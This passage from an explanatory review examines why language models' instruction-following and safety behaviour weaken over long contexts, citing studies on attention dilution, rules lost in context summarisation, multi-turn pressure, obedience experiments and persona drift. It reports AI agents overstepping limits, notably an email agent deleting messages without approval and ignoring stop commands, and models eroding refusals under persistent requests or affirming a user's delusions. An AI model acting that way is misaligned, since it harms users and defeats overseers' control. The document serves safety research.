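For the instruction to keep a 20% share of a 100,000-token context, δ has to be about 4.8, which gives each token of the instruction about 125 times the share of an ordinary token. At a million tokens, δ has to be about 7.1. The required δ grows by only about 2.3 each time the context becomes ten times longer, so a finite advantage is enough to maintain the 20% share at any given length.

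Attention is limited, so it might be a resource that people and models have in common. But a model does not use up attention by reading, because it divides the full amount across its context again for every token it writes.

### Why trained models differ from the simple case

Training adjusts the weights that produce the scores, so a model can learn to score instructions highly. The model also has many attention heads, each of which does this calculation separately and produces its own scores. An instruction could keep a large share of the attention in the few heads that matter for following it, even if its share in the others falls almost to zero.

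Later tokens can also carry the information in an instruction. If an operator tells a chatbot to answer in French, its first ten replies will be in French, and the model can use those replies to continue in French even if it gives the original instruction no attention.

A large share does not guarantee a large influence, either. Many trained models put a lot of attention on the very first token, which carries little information. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, therefore calls attention shares a misleading measure and looks at a model's internal state instead. The experiments follow two different prompts with exactly the same text, written by people, and track how far apart the model's internal states remain. After t tokens, the difference shrinks roughly as

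difference ∝ t^(−r)

In theory, equal attention would give r = 1 in a long enough text, so making the text ten times longer would leave a tenth of the difference. In trained models, r was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At 0.6, a tenfold increase leaves about a quarter. The prompt's influence therefore faded more slowly in trained models than it would with equal attention, but faster than in untrained models of the same design, where r was about 0.2 to 0.5. The measurements used small models and at most about 2,000 tokens, so they are weak evidence about a context of 100,000.

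Xiang also artificially increased models' attention to the instruction. The models then followed it better, although they began to repeat its wording. This suggests attention affects obedience. But in multi-turn conversations, where the improvement was only a trend, a boost that grew with the length of the text did no better than a constant one. If dilution by length were the main problem, the growing boost should have worked better.

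All of this concerns instructions in the context. Most refusals of plainly dangerous requests come from safety training, which is stored in the weights, so they don't depend on attention to earlier instructions. To refuse, the model only has to process the request, which usually comes last in a chat.

### Instructions that fade

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether chatbots keep following instructions as a conversation goes on. Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French". At every round they went back and replaced the partner's message with a test question, then ran a short program to check whether the answer still followed the instruction, for example by detecting French.

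In a test of 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less as the conversations went on, and began to follow its partner's. For example, a chatbot told to answer in French would drift towards cheerfulness if its partner had been told to be cheerful. This looks more like learning from examples than an effect of length, since the partner's messages show how to follow the partner's instruction. But the chatbot still drifted when Li and colleagues gave the partner no instruction, so that kind of imitation cannot be the whole cause.

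They then measured attention in one head of a smaller LLaMA2 model. The instruction's share of attention stayed almost flat while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. With equal scores, it would have shrunk smoothly with every token. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's own words stay close to what is already in the context, while another speaker's words bring in something new. If so, 1,000 tokens from a user may weaken an instruction more than 1,000 from the model. The researchers accept that their measurements show only that attention and obedience fell together.

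These models were from 2023, but others have since reported similar results. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that Robinette and colleagues found several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations grew, and that Yan and colleagues found models eventually returned to their default behaviour. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Gamage, which found that instructions not to do something weaken as a conversation gets longer. This matters for safety because many safety rules are prohibitions.

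Fading is not inevitable, though. Chen gave seven models from 2026 a rule such as "never email anyone outside the company", then unrelated work, then a request to break the rule. As long as the rule remained in the context, no model broke it. The contexts were only a few thousand tokens long, so fading may still occur in longer ones.

### Rules lost in a summary

An instruction can also disappear from the context. When an agent's context is nearly full, the software around it usually has a model summarise the work so far, deletes the original text and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the rule is no longer in the context for the model to attend to.

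In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. It deleted hundreds of them. She told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down. According to her explanation, reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary left out the instruction.

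Yue's explanation is plausible, but the published record does not prove it. When she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her rule, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. But her question repeated the rule, so a model that had lost it could have given the same answer. A lost rule also does not explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop. Yue wondered whether she had missed one of the "be proactive" instructions when she tried to remove them from its files beforehand.

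*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based on the incident. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a publicly available OpenAI model, and had to suggest email deletions and wait for approval. The software summarised the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. The agent then received a message telling it to continue, which did not approve any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before the summary, but it deleted some afterwards in 30 sessions.

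The rule remained in the summary in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing (37%). Comparing these two groups is fairer than comparing behaviour before and after the summary, because the message to continue came only after the summary. When the researchers repeated the rule in that message, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the missing rule is not the only problem. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

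Across a wider set of conversations and summarising methods, only 17% of the users' rules survived on average. In one set of agent sessions, about 90% of rules survived when the software summarised 10,000 tokens, but far fewer survived at 100,000. The summaries were about equally long, so the software had to fit ten times as much text into the same space, which left less room for a one-sentence rule.

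Chen separated the effect of deleting a rule from the effect of length more directly. The model GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it was visible in an unsummarised context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left the rule out, and the rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Across all seven models, summarising raised the violation rate from zero to 30%. Models that had never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, since emailing a lawyer outside the company is an ordinary request. Chen used very short summaries, which leave little room for rules, so rates in everyday use may be lower.

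When software summarises an agent's conversation, the agent can lose its rules but keep its skill. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming and research tasks. In the programming tasks, three rules forbade cheating, for example by downloading the original program. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and about two were missing by the tenth. Yet the two models with the longest context windows did about equally well whether the software summarised often or rarely. They could reread their own files to check their progress, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation. By contrast, Grok and GPT-4.1-nano lost much of their ability to do the work when their contexts were padded.

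The kind of rule also matters. In real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. In Chen's tests, violations rose by 50 percentage points for a company's own rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for things that safety training already discourages. No model revealed a customer's social security number, whether or not the summary kept the rule against it, because training had put that refusal in the weights, which summarising does not change.

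## Persistent pressure over many turns

Padding and lost instructions can change a model's behaviour without anyone arguing with it. A user who wants something harmful can also just keep asking. The simulated user in Salmani and Lewis's experiment did this, pursuing one aim throughout and using none of the known tricks for getting around safety training.

### From the first reply to the fifty-first

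Besides the small Llama model, Salmani and Lewis tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download. The two requests were for specialised medical advice and for dangerous information about building weapons. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard 4 labelled safe. The sixth reply is at depth 11, where the branching experiment ended, and the fifty-first is at depth 101.

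| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline began at depth 3 or 4, around the second reply. Averaged over the six rows, the share of safe replies fell from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply, then to about 30% over the next 45. Most earlier tests of this kind lasted three to ten turns, so the shortest would have ended before nearly all of the drop.

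These figures are shares of replies, and the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply must be at least as high. For example, 85% of the fifty-first replies in Gemma's conversations about medical advice were unsafe, so at least 85% of those conversations included an unsafe reply. The experiment used only two requests, so it cannot show how common such failures are, and Salmani and Lewis do not claim that it does.

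### Does the history matter?

The simulated user's messages also became milder. Llama Guard labelled many of the early ones unsafe, but after a depth of 30 to 40 it labelled around half or more of them safe for much of the conversation. The model's replies, however, did not become safer. Salmani and Lewis think the replies depend on the history of the conversation, including the model's own earlier concessions. They argue that if each reply depended only on the message just before it, milder messages should have brought safer replies.

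But the user may have become milder because the model had given in. A person who is getting what they want has less reason to press, and the same may be true of a language model playing the user. If so, the unsafe replies caused the milder messages, and we should expect the user's messages to get milder as unsafe replies become more common.

A mild message can still serve the harmful aim, as Salmani and Lewis acknowledge. "Could you explain that last part?" is harmless on its own, but a helpful answer would be harmful if the last part was about building a weapon. The model needs the earlier text to know what such a message is asking for. It would be more worrying if that text also made the model more willing to grant a request it would otherwise refuse. To test for this, researchers could end many different conversations with the same self-contained request and compare the answers.

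Some of those conversations should be neutral. For example, a user could chat about gardening for 50 rounds and then make the harmful request. If the model complied as often as it did after 50 rounds of pressure, the pressure would not be the cause. Salmani and Lewis had no neutral conversations of equal length, and the padding experiments don't help much in predicting the result, since extra text made some models refuse less and another refuse more.

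They also used only one judge, Llama Guard, which might label an ordinary reply unsafe because the conversation around it is alarming. But it labelled fewer of the user's messages unsafe as the conversations grew, which it should not have done if it had simply become stricter. Salmani and Lewis mention an initial check comparing scoring with and without the rest of the conversation, but they give no figures for it. Human reviewers would be a better check, particularly for medical advice, where it can be hard to tell general information from an unsafe answer.

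### How one concession leads to another

A persistent user would probably get an unsafe reply eventually, even from a model that never weakened. If each reply has a probability p of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, a user who asks 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The fiftieth reply would still be safe 95% of the time, because this calculation treats each reply as independent of the earlier ones. In the experiment, however, the share of safe replies fell, so the growing conversation must have made unsafe replies more likely.

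An early concession could be why a model's safety behaviour weakens under persistent pressure. Suppose a model declines to recommend a dose of a drug, but when the user asks again, it explains in general terms how doctors choose one. Because that explanation stays in the context, the next reply continues a text in which the assistant has already started to discuss doses. A slightly more specific answer then fits what came before.

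This resembles many-shot jailbreaking, except that the model writes the bad examples itself. Two earlier findings suggest that such examples could have a strong effect. Dai and Patel found that harmful examples had more effect when they were next to the final request, and Liu and colleagues found that reckless advice influenced Gemini far more when it appeared as an assistant's replies. A concession the model has just made is both next to the user's latest request and in an assistant's reply. But before its sixth reply a model can have written at most five such examples, and five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0. Each concession would have to affect the model much more than an ordinary example does, perhaps because it concerns what the user is still asking for.

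A simple formula shows how concessions could produce the pattern in the table. Let sₖ be the share of safe replies at reply k, a the chance that an unsafe reply follows a safe one, and b the chance that a safe reply follows an unsafe one. Then

sₖ₊₁ = (1 − a)sₖ + b(1 − sₖ)

If every first reply is safe, the chance of giving in after a safe reply (a) is 16%, and the chance of going back to refusing after an unsafe one (b) is 7%, then the share of safe replies falls to 49% by the sixth reply and levels off at b / (a + b), or about 30%. Both figures match the experiment's averages, but a formula with two adjustable values can match almost any two averages, so the match is not evidence that the formula is right. The formula also levels off by about the twentieth reply, whereas the measured rates kept drifting down. Still, it shows that the share of safe replies can fall steeply and then much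 more slowly without anything running out, as long as the model is less likely to go back to refusing than to give in.

Salmani and Lewis's branching conversations could test this directly. At some turns, one of the two alternative replies must have been safe and the other unsafe. The conversation before that point was identical, so any consistent difference between the branches afterwards would come from those replies. If concessions lead to more concessions, the branch with the unsafe reply should later contain more of them. The branch with the safe reply should contain more if refusing uses up a reserve of willpower. Salmani and Lewis published only the averages at each depth, which are not enough to test either prediction.

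### A foot in the door

People are also more likely to agree to a large request if they have already agreed to a small one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Fewer than 20% agreed when this was the first request, compared with about three-quarters of those who had earlier agreed to display a small sign about safe driving.

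As with ego depletion, later experiments found a far smaller average effect than the famous first result. Meta-analyses in the 1980s found an average correlation below 0.2 between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one, and many studies found no effect or the opposite one. A correlation of 0.2 would mean, for example, that 60% of people agreed instead of 40%.

A common explanation is that people draw conclusions about themselves from what they have done. Someone who has put up a small sign may start to see herself as a supporter of road safety. This is similar to the Bayesian account of language models, in which the assistant's earlier replies are evidence about what kind of character is speaking. Unlike a person, whose new view of herself can last into the next week, a model is affected by an earlier concession only if the concession is in its context.

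The foot-in-the-door comparison only partly fits the experiment on persistent users. Freedman and Fraser began with a request that hardly anyone minded, but Salmani and Lewis's simulated user asked for the harmful thing at once, which is more like nagging. If there was a foot-in-the-door effect, it came from the model's first partial answer.

### Milgram's experiment with language models

In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks that started weak and grew stronger. The shocks were fake. According to *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), 26 of 40 participants continued to the end of the series of 30 shocks. The same paper describes an early simulation with a language model, in which obedience also declined over the series, with a sharp drop at 300 volts, when the victim starts refusing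 to take part. Because the model's training data could have included accounts of Milgram's experiment, the researchers also wrote a new scenario with a different setup.

In 2026, another team put 11 open-weight models in the participant's place. A scripted program played the experimenter and the victim. The model had to say whether it pressed each of 12 buttons, and it could add a comment. When the model refused, the experimenter insisted, up to five times in a trial. If the model still refused after that, the trial ended. The team ran eight versions of the experiment with 30 trials per model in each, for a total of 2,640 trials.

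They report that most models reached or approached the last button, but the models pressed it in only about 30% of all trials, less than half the rate among Milgram's participants. Gemma-3n and LFM2-24B pressed it in almost every trial, while MiniMax-M2.5 pressed it once in 240 trials and Kimi-K2.5 never did.

Some models complied after refusing. In its most extreme trials, GPT-OSS-20B refused to press the first button but went on to press the last. The software may have contributed to this, because it discarded any reply in the wrong format and prompted the model again. GPT-OSS-20B produced at least four times as many badly formatted replies as correctly formatted refusals, and the team suspects that most of the badly formatted replies were also refusals. If so, a model could refuse, have its refusal discarded, and comply on the second attempt without anyone pressuring it.

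Half the versions tested whether a record of compliance makes models more likely to keep complying. In these, the software wrote "pressed" in the model's name at every odd-numbered button, without giving it a choice. Models first refused at button 9.05 on average, compared with 7.50 when they made every choice themselves. The team attributes one button of this delay to the model having fewer opportunities to refuse, and the rest to the false record. But this assumes that each model starts refusing at a fixed point. If refusal is partly random, halving the opportunities could delay the first refusal by more than one button even if the record had no effect.

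Another comparison avoids this problem. In half the versions, the software deleted the model's comments from the conversation, including any reluctance it had expressed, and kept only the record of what it had pressed or refused. Models reached the last button in 36% of trials without their comments and 25% with them. The team did no significance tests, but with 1,320 trials in each condition, the difference is about six times what we would expect from chance alone. The result might not hold for other models, but for these 11, leaving earlier doubts in the context seems to have made later refusals more likely, which fits poorly with the idea that resisting wears a model out.

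No version started at the last button, so the experiment does not show that the gradual increase made the models more obedient. The models that pressed the last button might have done so immediately if asked. The models may also have recognised the famous experiment and continued the story they knew, in which most participants obeyed.

### Tests of deployed chatbots

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in "common, short exchanges" and could be less reliable in long interactions. It later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. If this means that 95% of whole conversations are safe, few users will see a failure, but if it means 95% of replies, someone who has a long conversation about a dangerous subject probably will.

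Anthropic publishes separate results for single requests and whole conversations. For the conversations, its policy experts describe a simulated user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model writes the user's messages. The tested model passes a conversation only if it behaves appropriately throughout. The results below are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September. The last column is for claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, where the model also receives standing instructions from the company.

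| Subject | Single requests, no instructions | Conversations, no instructions | Conversations on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Election integrity | 99.67% | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

The fall from 99.30% to 60% compares scores that measure different things. The model passes a single request if its reply does not help with the harm, whereas graders judge a conversation by a separate set of criteria for each subject and fail it for one poor reply. A model that passed 99.3% of the time, independently at each reply, would get through ten replies without a failure about 93% of the time. Fable 5.1's 60% is much lower than this calculation would predict, unless the conversations were very long. Stricter grading, a more skilful user and a real weakening over the conversation could each explain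 the difference, but the scores do not show how much each contributed.

The results on self-harm have not clearly improved from one model to the next. Without instructions, Anthropic's other 2026 models in these tests scored between 54% and 69%, with overlapping margins of error. The standing instructions on claude.ai made a much larger difference than the choice of model.

Anthropic's reviewers also read the conversations, and their comments are closer to direct evidence of weakening. They found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes "relaxed a line it had already drawn". They did not find this in every test. When one simulated user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities, the model declined every time. But while declining, it described how someone could put such a list together, so a persistent user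 can get part of what they want even when the model refuses.

Longer conversations can also make a model safer, because they give it more information about the user. In a test of Claude Opus 5, a simulated user asked for research on how abusers groom children. The model assumed good intentions and gave more detail than Anthropic thought wise, but it refused in later turns, as the user's bad intent became clearer. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation than previous models had.

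OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to use earlier messages in this way. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The tests were deliberately difficult, with an earlier part of the conversation changing the meaning of a later request. OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

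## Drift away from the trained assistant character

Salmani and Lewis simulated a user who sought something harmful from the start. A model's behaviour can also get worse with a user who only wants comfort or a discussion of whether machines are conscious. One explanation is persona drift, in which a model moves away from the assistant character its developers trained it to show. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in the internal calculations of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

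### From 275 roles to one axis

Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they used five different instructions and asked the same 240 questions under each one, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A separate model judged whether each reply was in character, and the researchers dropped those that were not.

While a model writes, each layer of its calculation produces thousands of numbers for every token, called activations. Lu and colleagues recorded these at a middle layer and averaged them over the replies for each role, so that every role became a single list of numbers. They did the same for replies in which the model had no role, or only an instruction such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the difference:

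a = (average for the default assistant) − (average of the roles)

The position of any later reply on this axis is its projection,

p = (h · a) / |a|

where h is the average of the activations during the reply, the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a.

Suppose there were only two activations, with averages of (6, 2) for the default assistant and (2, −1) for the roles. The axis is (4, 3), with length 5. The default assistant's position is 6 and the average role's is 1. A reply with activations of (5, 1) has a position of 4.6, so on this axis the model is closer to the default assistant than to the average role.

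The Assistant Axis might have meant very little, since any two sets of replies will differ in some direction. Lu and colleagues therefore also looked for the direction in which the roles differed most from one another. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as the bard and the ghost to consultants and evaluators, with the default assistant very near the consultants' end. It was also similar to the Assistant Axis.

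Much of the axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues took Gemma and Llama models without that training and pushed their activations towards the assistant end. The models then more often described themselves as helpful people, such as therapists or consultants. This fits the Bayesian account, in which assistant training raises the probability of one character among the many the model has already learned.

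### Pushing a model along the axis

A model's position might correlate with its behaviour without affecting it. To test whether it did affect behaviour, Lu and colleagues used activation steering. In the example above, this means adding a multiple of (4, 3) to the activations to raise the position, or subtracting it to lower the position.

The researchers first told the models to play a role, such as a lawyer or an economist. Models usually accept such roles while still saying that they are an AI. When pushed away from the assistant end, they more often claimed to be someone else. Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical prose regardless of the role.

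The second test used 1,100 prompts that each combined a harmful character, such as a people trafficker, with a question on the same subject. Without steering, the models gave harmful replies to 65–89% of these prompts, compared with at most 4.5% when the question came alone. Steering towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful replies. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

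Steering away from the assistant end made harmful replies only slightly more common, perhaps because they were already too common to rise much. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes a similar test in nine languages that began from a lower rate. The model clearly helped with 51% of harmful requests without steering, 23% when steered towards the assistant and 58% when steered away from it. The steering away was weaker, which may explain part of the difference. But both studies suggest that being near the assistant end prevents harmful replies more reliably than moving away from it causes them.

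### Conversations that cause drift

Lu and colleagues tested whether models move along the axis without steering by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The conversations covered coding, writing, emotional problems people might take to a therapist, and the philosophy of AI. For each subject, the researchers invented five users with 20 topics each, such as a graduate student who felt paralysed whenever her adviser gave minor feedback. They ran the resulting 100 scenarios per subject with every pairing of three tested models and three models playing the user, for about 3,600 conversations in all.

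In coding and writing conversations, the models mostly stayed within the normal range for the assistant. In conversations about emotional problems and AI, all three ended up much closer to the role-playing end, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted furthest in philosophy conversations, and Gemma also drifted a little in writing conversations, probably because some users asked for a particular literary voice.

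The number of turns alone cannot explain the drift, since coding conversations could run for just as many turns. Lu and colleagues grouped the user messages by meaning and found that those just before low positions disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience was like, or requested a specific authorial voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions came before high positions.

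Real users might cause less drift than this. The simulated users' instructions described their purpose as "evoking interesting persona behavior", which may have made them more provocative than someone who just wants help. But the instruction was the same for every subject, so it does not explain why the subjects differed.

### Drift and harmful replies

Drift matters for safety only if a model that has drifted behaves worse. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

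A correlation of that size means position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Some of the remaining variation depends on which character the model has moved towards. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Harmful replies were very rare near the assistant end.

The role was still in the context when the harmful question was asked, so it could have caused both the low position and the harmful answer. The steering tests are better evidence that position itself matters. But both sets of tests used deliberate role-play, and the researchers did not report how often ordinary conversations about feelings or philosophy led to harmful replies.

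In one of the researchers' examples, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen was cautious at first, but its position along the axis fell as the user pushed back. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another example, Llama gradually presented itself as a user's special companion, and later failed to recognise signs that the user was suicidal. When the researchers replayed the same user messages while limiting how far the models could move along the axis, both gave safer replies. These few conversations cannot show how common such failures are, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

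### The latest message

Lu and colleagues' analysis suggests that the model's position on the axis in these conversations depends mostly on the latest user message. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the research for general readers, instead describes a steady drift, which sounds like something running down. Lu and colleagues turned the meaning of each user message into a list of numbers, and used these to predict the next reply's position on the axis and how far it had moved since the previous reply. The message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in movement.

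Suppose a model starts at position 10 and receives the messages in the table. In the middle column, the position depends only on the latest message and is 10 after a coding message and 5 after an emotional one. In the right-hand column, the position is a reserve that falls by 2 with each emotional message and rises by 1 with each coding message, up to a maximum of 10.

| Message | Position if the latest message sets it | Position if it is a reserve |
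|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 10 |
| Emotional | 5 | 8 |
| Emotional | 5 | 6 |
| Coding | 10 | 7 |
| Emotional | 5 | 5 |

If the model draws on a reserve, an emotional message always moves it by the same amount, say a drop of 2, but can leave it at 8, 6 or 5 depending on what came before. The message should then predict the movement better than it predicts the position. If the latest message sets the position, an emotional message always leaves the model at 5, whether that takes a drop of 5 or no movement. Lu and colleagues found this second pattern. A reserve that refilled completely between messages would also fit, but it would carry nothing over to the next reply, and the reserve was meant to explain that carry-over.

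One of their examples shows the same thing in a single conversation. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen began far from the assistant end. It moved further away when the user asked about the broker's background, and moved back when the user asked for practical explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these explanations, Qwen was in its normal range and refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had answered the earlier unethical questions every time. If replying used up a reserve, the extra replies should have made Qwen less likely to refuse.

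A small experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also suggests that a model does not hold its position on the axis between replies. The experiment used a conversation that draws Qwen into a persona called Aura. Keeping Qwen near the assistant end of the axis while it wrote its replies had little effect on its position while it read the user's next message. The model seems to take up a character again each time it writes, possibly using stored results from its earlier replies. The experiment tested only one conversation with one model, so other conversations might give a different result.

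### How history still matters

Lu and colleagues point out that the user's latest message depends on the earlier conversation. One of their simulated users complained, "You're still hedging", which makes sense only if the model has hedged before. A warm reply may also lead the user to confide more, which then brings an even warmer reply. The conversation can drift far this way even if each reply responds only to the message just before it.

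The regression also does not rule out a more direct effect of conversation history. Messages within a conversation resemble one another, and late messages may differ from early ones. If a model's position did fall gradually during conversations about distress, a message typical of the end of such a conversation would predict a low position without having caused it. Including the previous position in the regression would be a fairer test.

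It is easiest to see how conversational partners affect each other when both are language models. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on subjects such as social policy. They compared the meaning and style of the replies, but did not look at activations. Different models began with similar replies, then each moved towards its own region of meaning and style, and ended up in much the same place when the researchers repeated the debate. When two different models debated, each pulled the other towards its own region, though not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Where a conversation ends up therefore depends on the participants as well as its length.

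### Tests on larger models

Lu and colleagues studied none of the most capable models of the time. Measuring the axis requires access to a model's activations, and companies do not give outside researchers that access for their leading models. Later tests have therefore relied on what the models write.

In the largest study, *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a real programming session in which Claude had carried out 9,643 steps. They copied the context at 12 points and gave each copy to 23 models, followed by the same few questions. One question was which programming language the model liked best. In a fresh chat, a model might answer that it has no preferences, but after the session it might choose Python. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. For comparison, the models also answered the questions after meaningless text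 of the same length.

In 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the meaningless text. Because the question was identical, this difference must come from the earlier context, so the latest message alone does not determine the score. This result does not contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model near the assistant end, because they measured the model while it was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues asked it about itself afterwards.

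But the drift did not build up as the work went on. Across 57 sessions, it was present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted at the first step and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted between the fifth and the 25th, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift within 1,500 steps. Sessions that were shuffled or came from an unrelated project produced similar drift. This looks more like picking up a manner of speaking from the surrounding text than like getting tired, especially since most of the 23 models were reading a session that another model had written.

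The size of the effect is uncertain. Ding and colleagues had five models judge answers from across the 57 sessions. The judges' ratings agreed on which models drifted more, but not on whether the average score had fallen at all. An extension in September 2026 found a large drop of 1.20 points in Claude Opus 5, an intermediate drop in Claude Fable 5.1, and almost none in GPT-6, so newer models are not all more stable. The questions were about preferences and identity, and a change in those answers, such as stating a liking for Python, does not in itself make a model dangerous.

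Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the drift in Qwen 3 32B by steering it back along Lu and colleagues' axis. The model's position on the axis recovered, but its answers did not sound any more like the usual assistant, and their average score fell slightly. Ding and colleagues tried only one layer and a few steering strengths, so another setting might have worked. The axis may also matter more for whether a model plays a harmful character than for whether it claims to have a favourite programming language. Lu and colleagues doubt that a single linear direction can capture everything about the assistant character.

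## What restores the behaviour in people and in models

A remedy that restores self-control in people or safety behaviour in models can be evidence of what weakened it, but some remedies work without removing the cause. In *Mechanisms of Self-Control Failure*, Muraven and Slessareva point out that people can make up for lost sleep with coffee and extra effort, but that most of us would still prefer an airline pilot who had slept.

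Researchers mostly tested the human remedies after a first task lasting a few minutes. Such tasks had little or no effect in large replications, so there may have been almost nothing to restore. Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, had already advised researchers to establish whether the effect exists before developing the theory further.

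### A good reason to persist

Muraven and Slessareva ran three experiments on whether people can overcome depletion when they have a reason to. In the first, 43 students spent five minutes either trying not to think of a white bear or memorising words, then tried to trace two impossible figures. The experimenter told some of them that the research might lead to treatments for Alzheimer's disease. Among students who had suppressed thoughts of the bear, those with this reason kept trying for about 31 minutes, and those without it for about 21. (The text of the paper gives these times in seconds, but its graph and the 45-minute limit show that they are minutes.)

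In the second experiment, 82 students gave a short speech, some while avoiding "um" and "er", and then practised a frustrating ball-and-maze game for as long as they liked. When the experimenter said that practice hardly helped, the students who had avoided the filler words stopped after 165 seconds and the others after 242. When the experimenter said that practice might help, the two groups lasted 341 and 315 seconds, which is not a significant difference.

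In the third experiment, ninety-seven students watched five minutes of comedy, some while keeping a straight face. They were then paid either 1 cent or 25 cents an ounce to drink as much as they wanted of an orange drink made with either sugar or vinegar. Among those who had kept a straight face, students paid 25 cents an ounce drank 2.4 times as much of the vinegar version as those paid 1 cent. Pay made no significant difference to how much of the sweet version people drank.

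These results are evidence against an empty reserve of willpower, but they fit both Baumeister's later theory and a shift in motivation. Muraven and Slessareva included the sweet drink to rule out a general loss of motivation. But someone whose motivation had shifted from duties to wants would also be happy to drink it, so the result does not show which explanation is right.

The evidence is also thin. The first experiment had about 11 people in each of its four groups, so a comparison between two groups had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 1.2 standard deviations. In the third experiment, the main comparison was not significant (p = 0.08), and part of the pattern arose because students who had laughed freely drank slightly less vinegar when the pay was better. Muraven and Slessareva argue that suppressing thoughts was no more frustrating than memorising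 words, and estimate that they had about a 70% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. With 43 people, the chance was closer to 25%, so frustration could still explain why some students gave up.

In 2012, Vohs and colleagues listed two more remedies from earlier studies. Thinking about one's values offset depletion, and people who believed they had drunk caffeine were less aggressive after using self-control. Neither remedy supplies energy, so if the results are real, they favour an explanation based on motivation or belief.

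### Sugar, swallowed or only tasted

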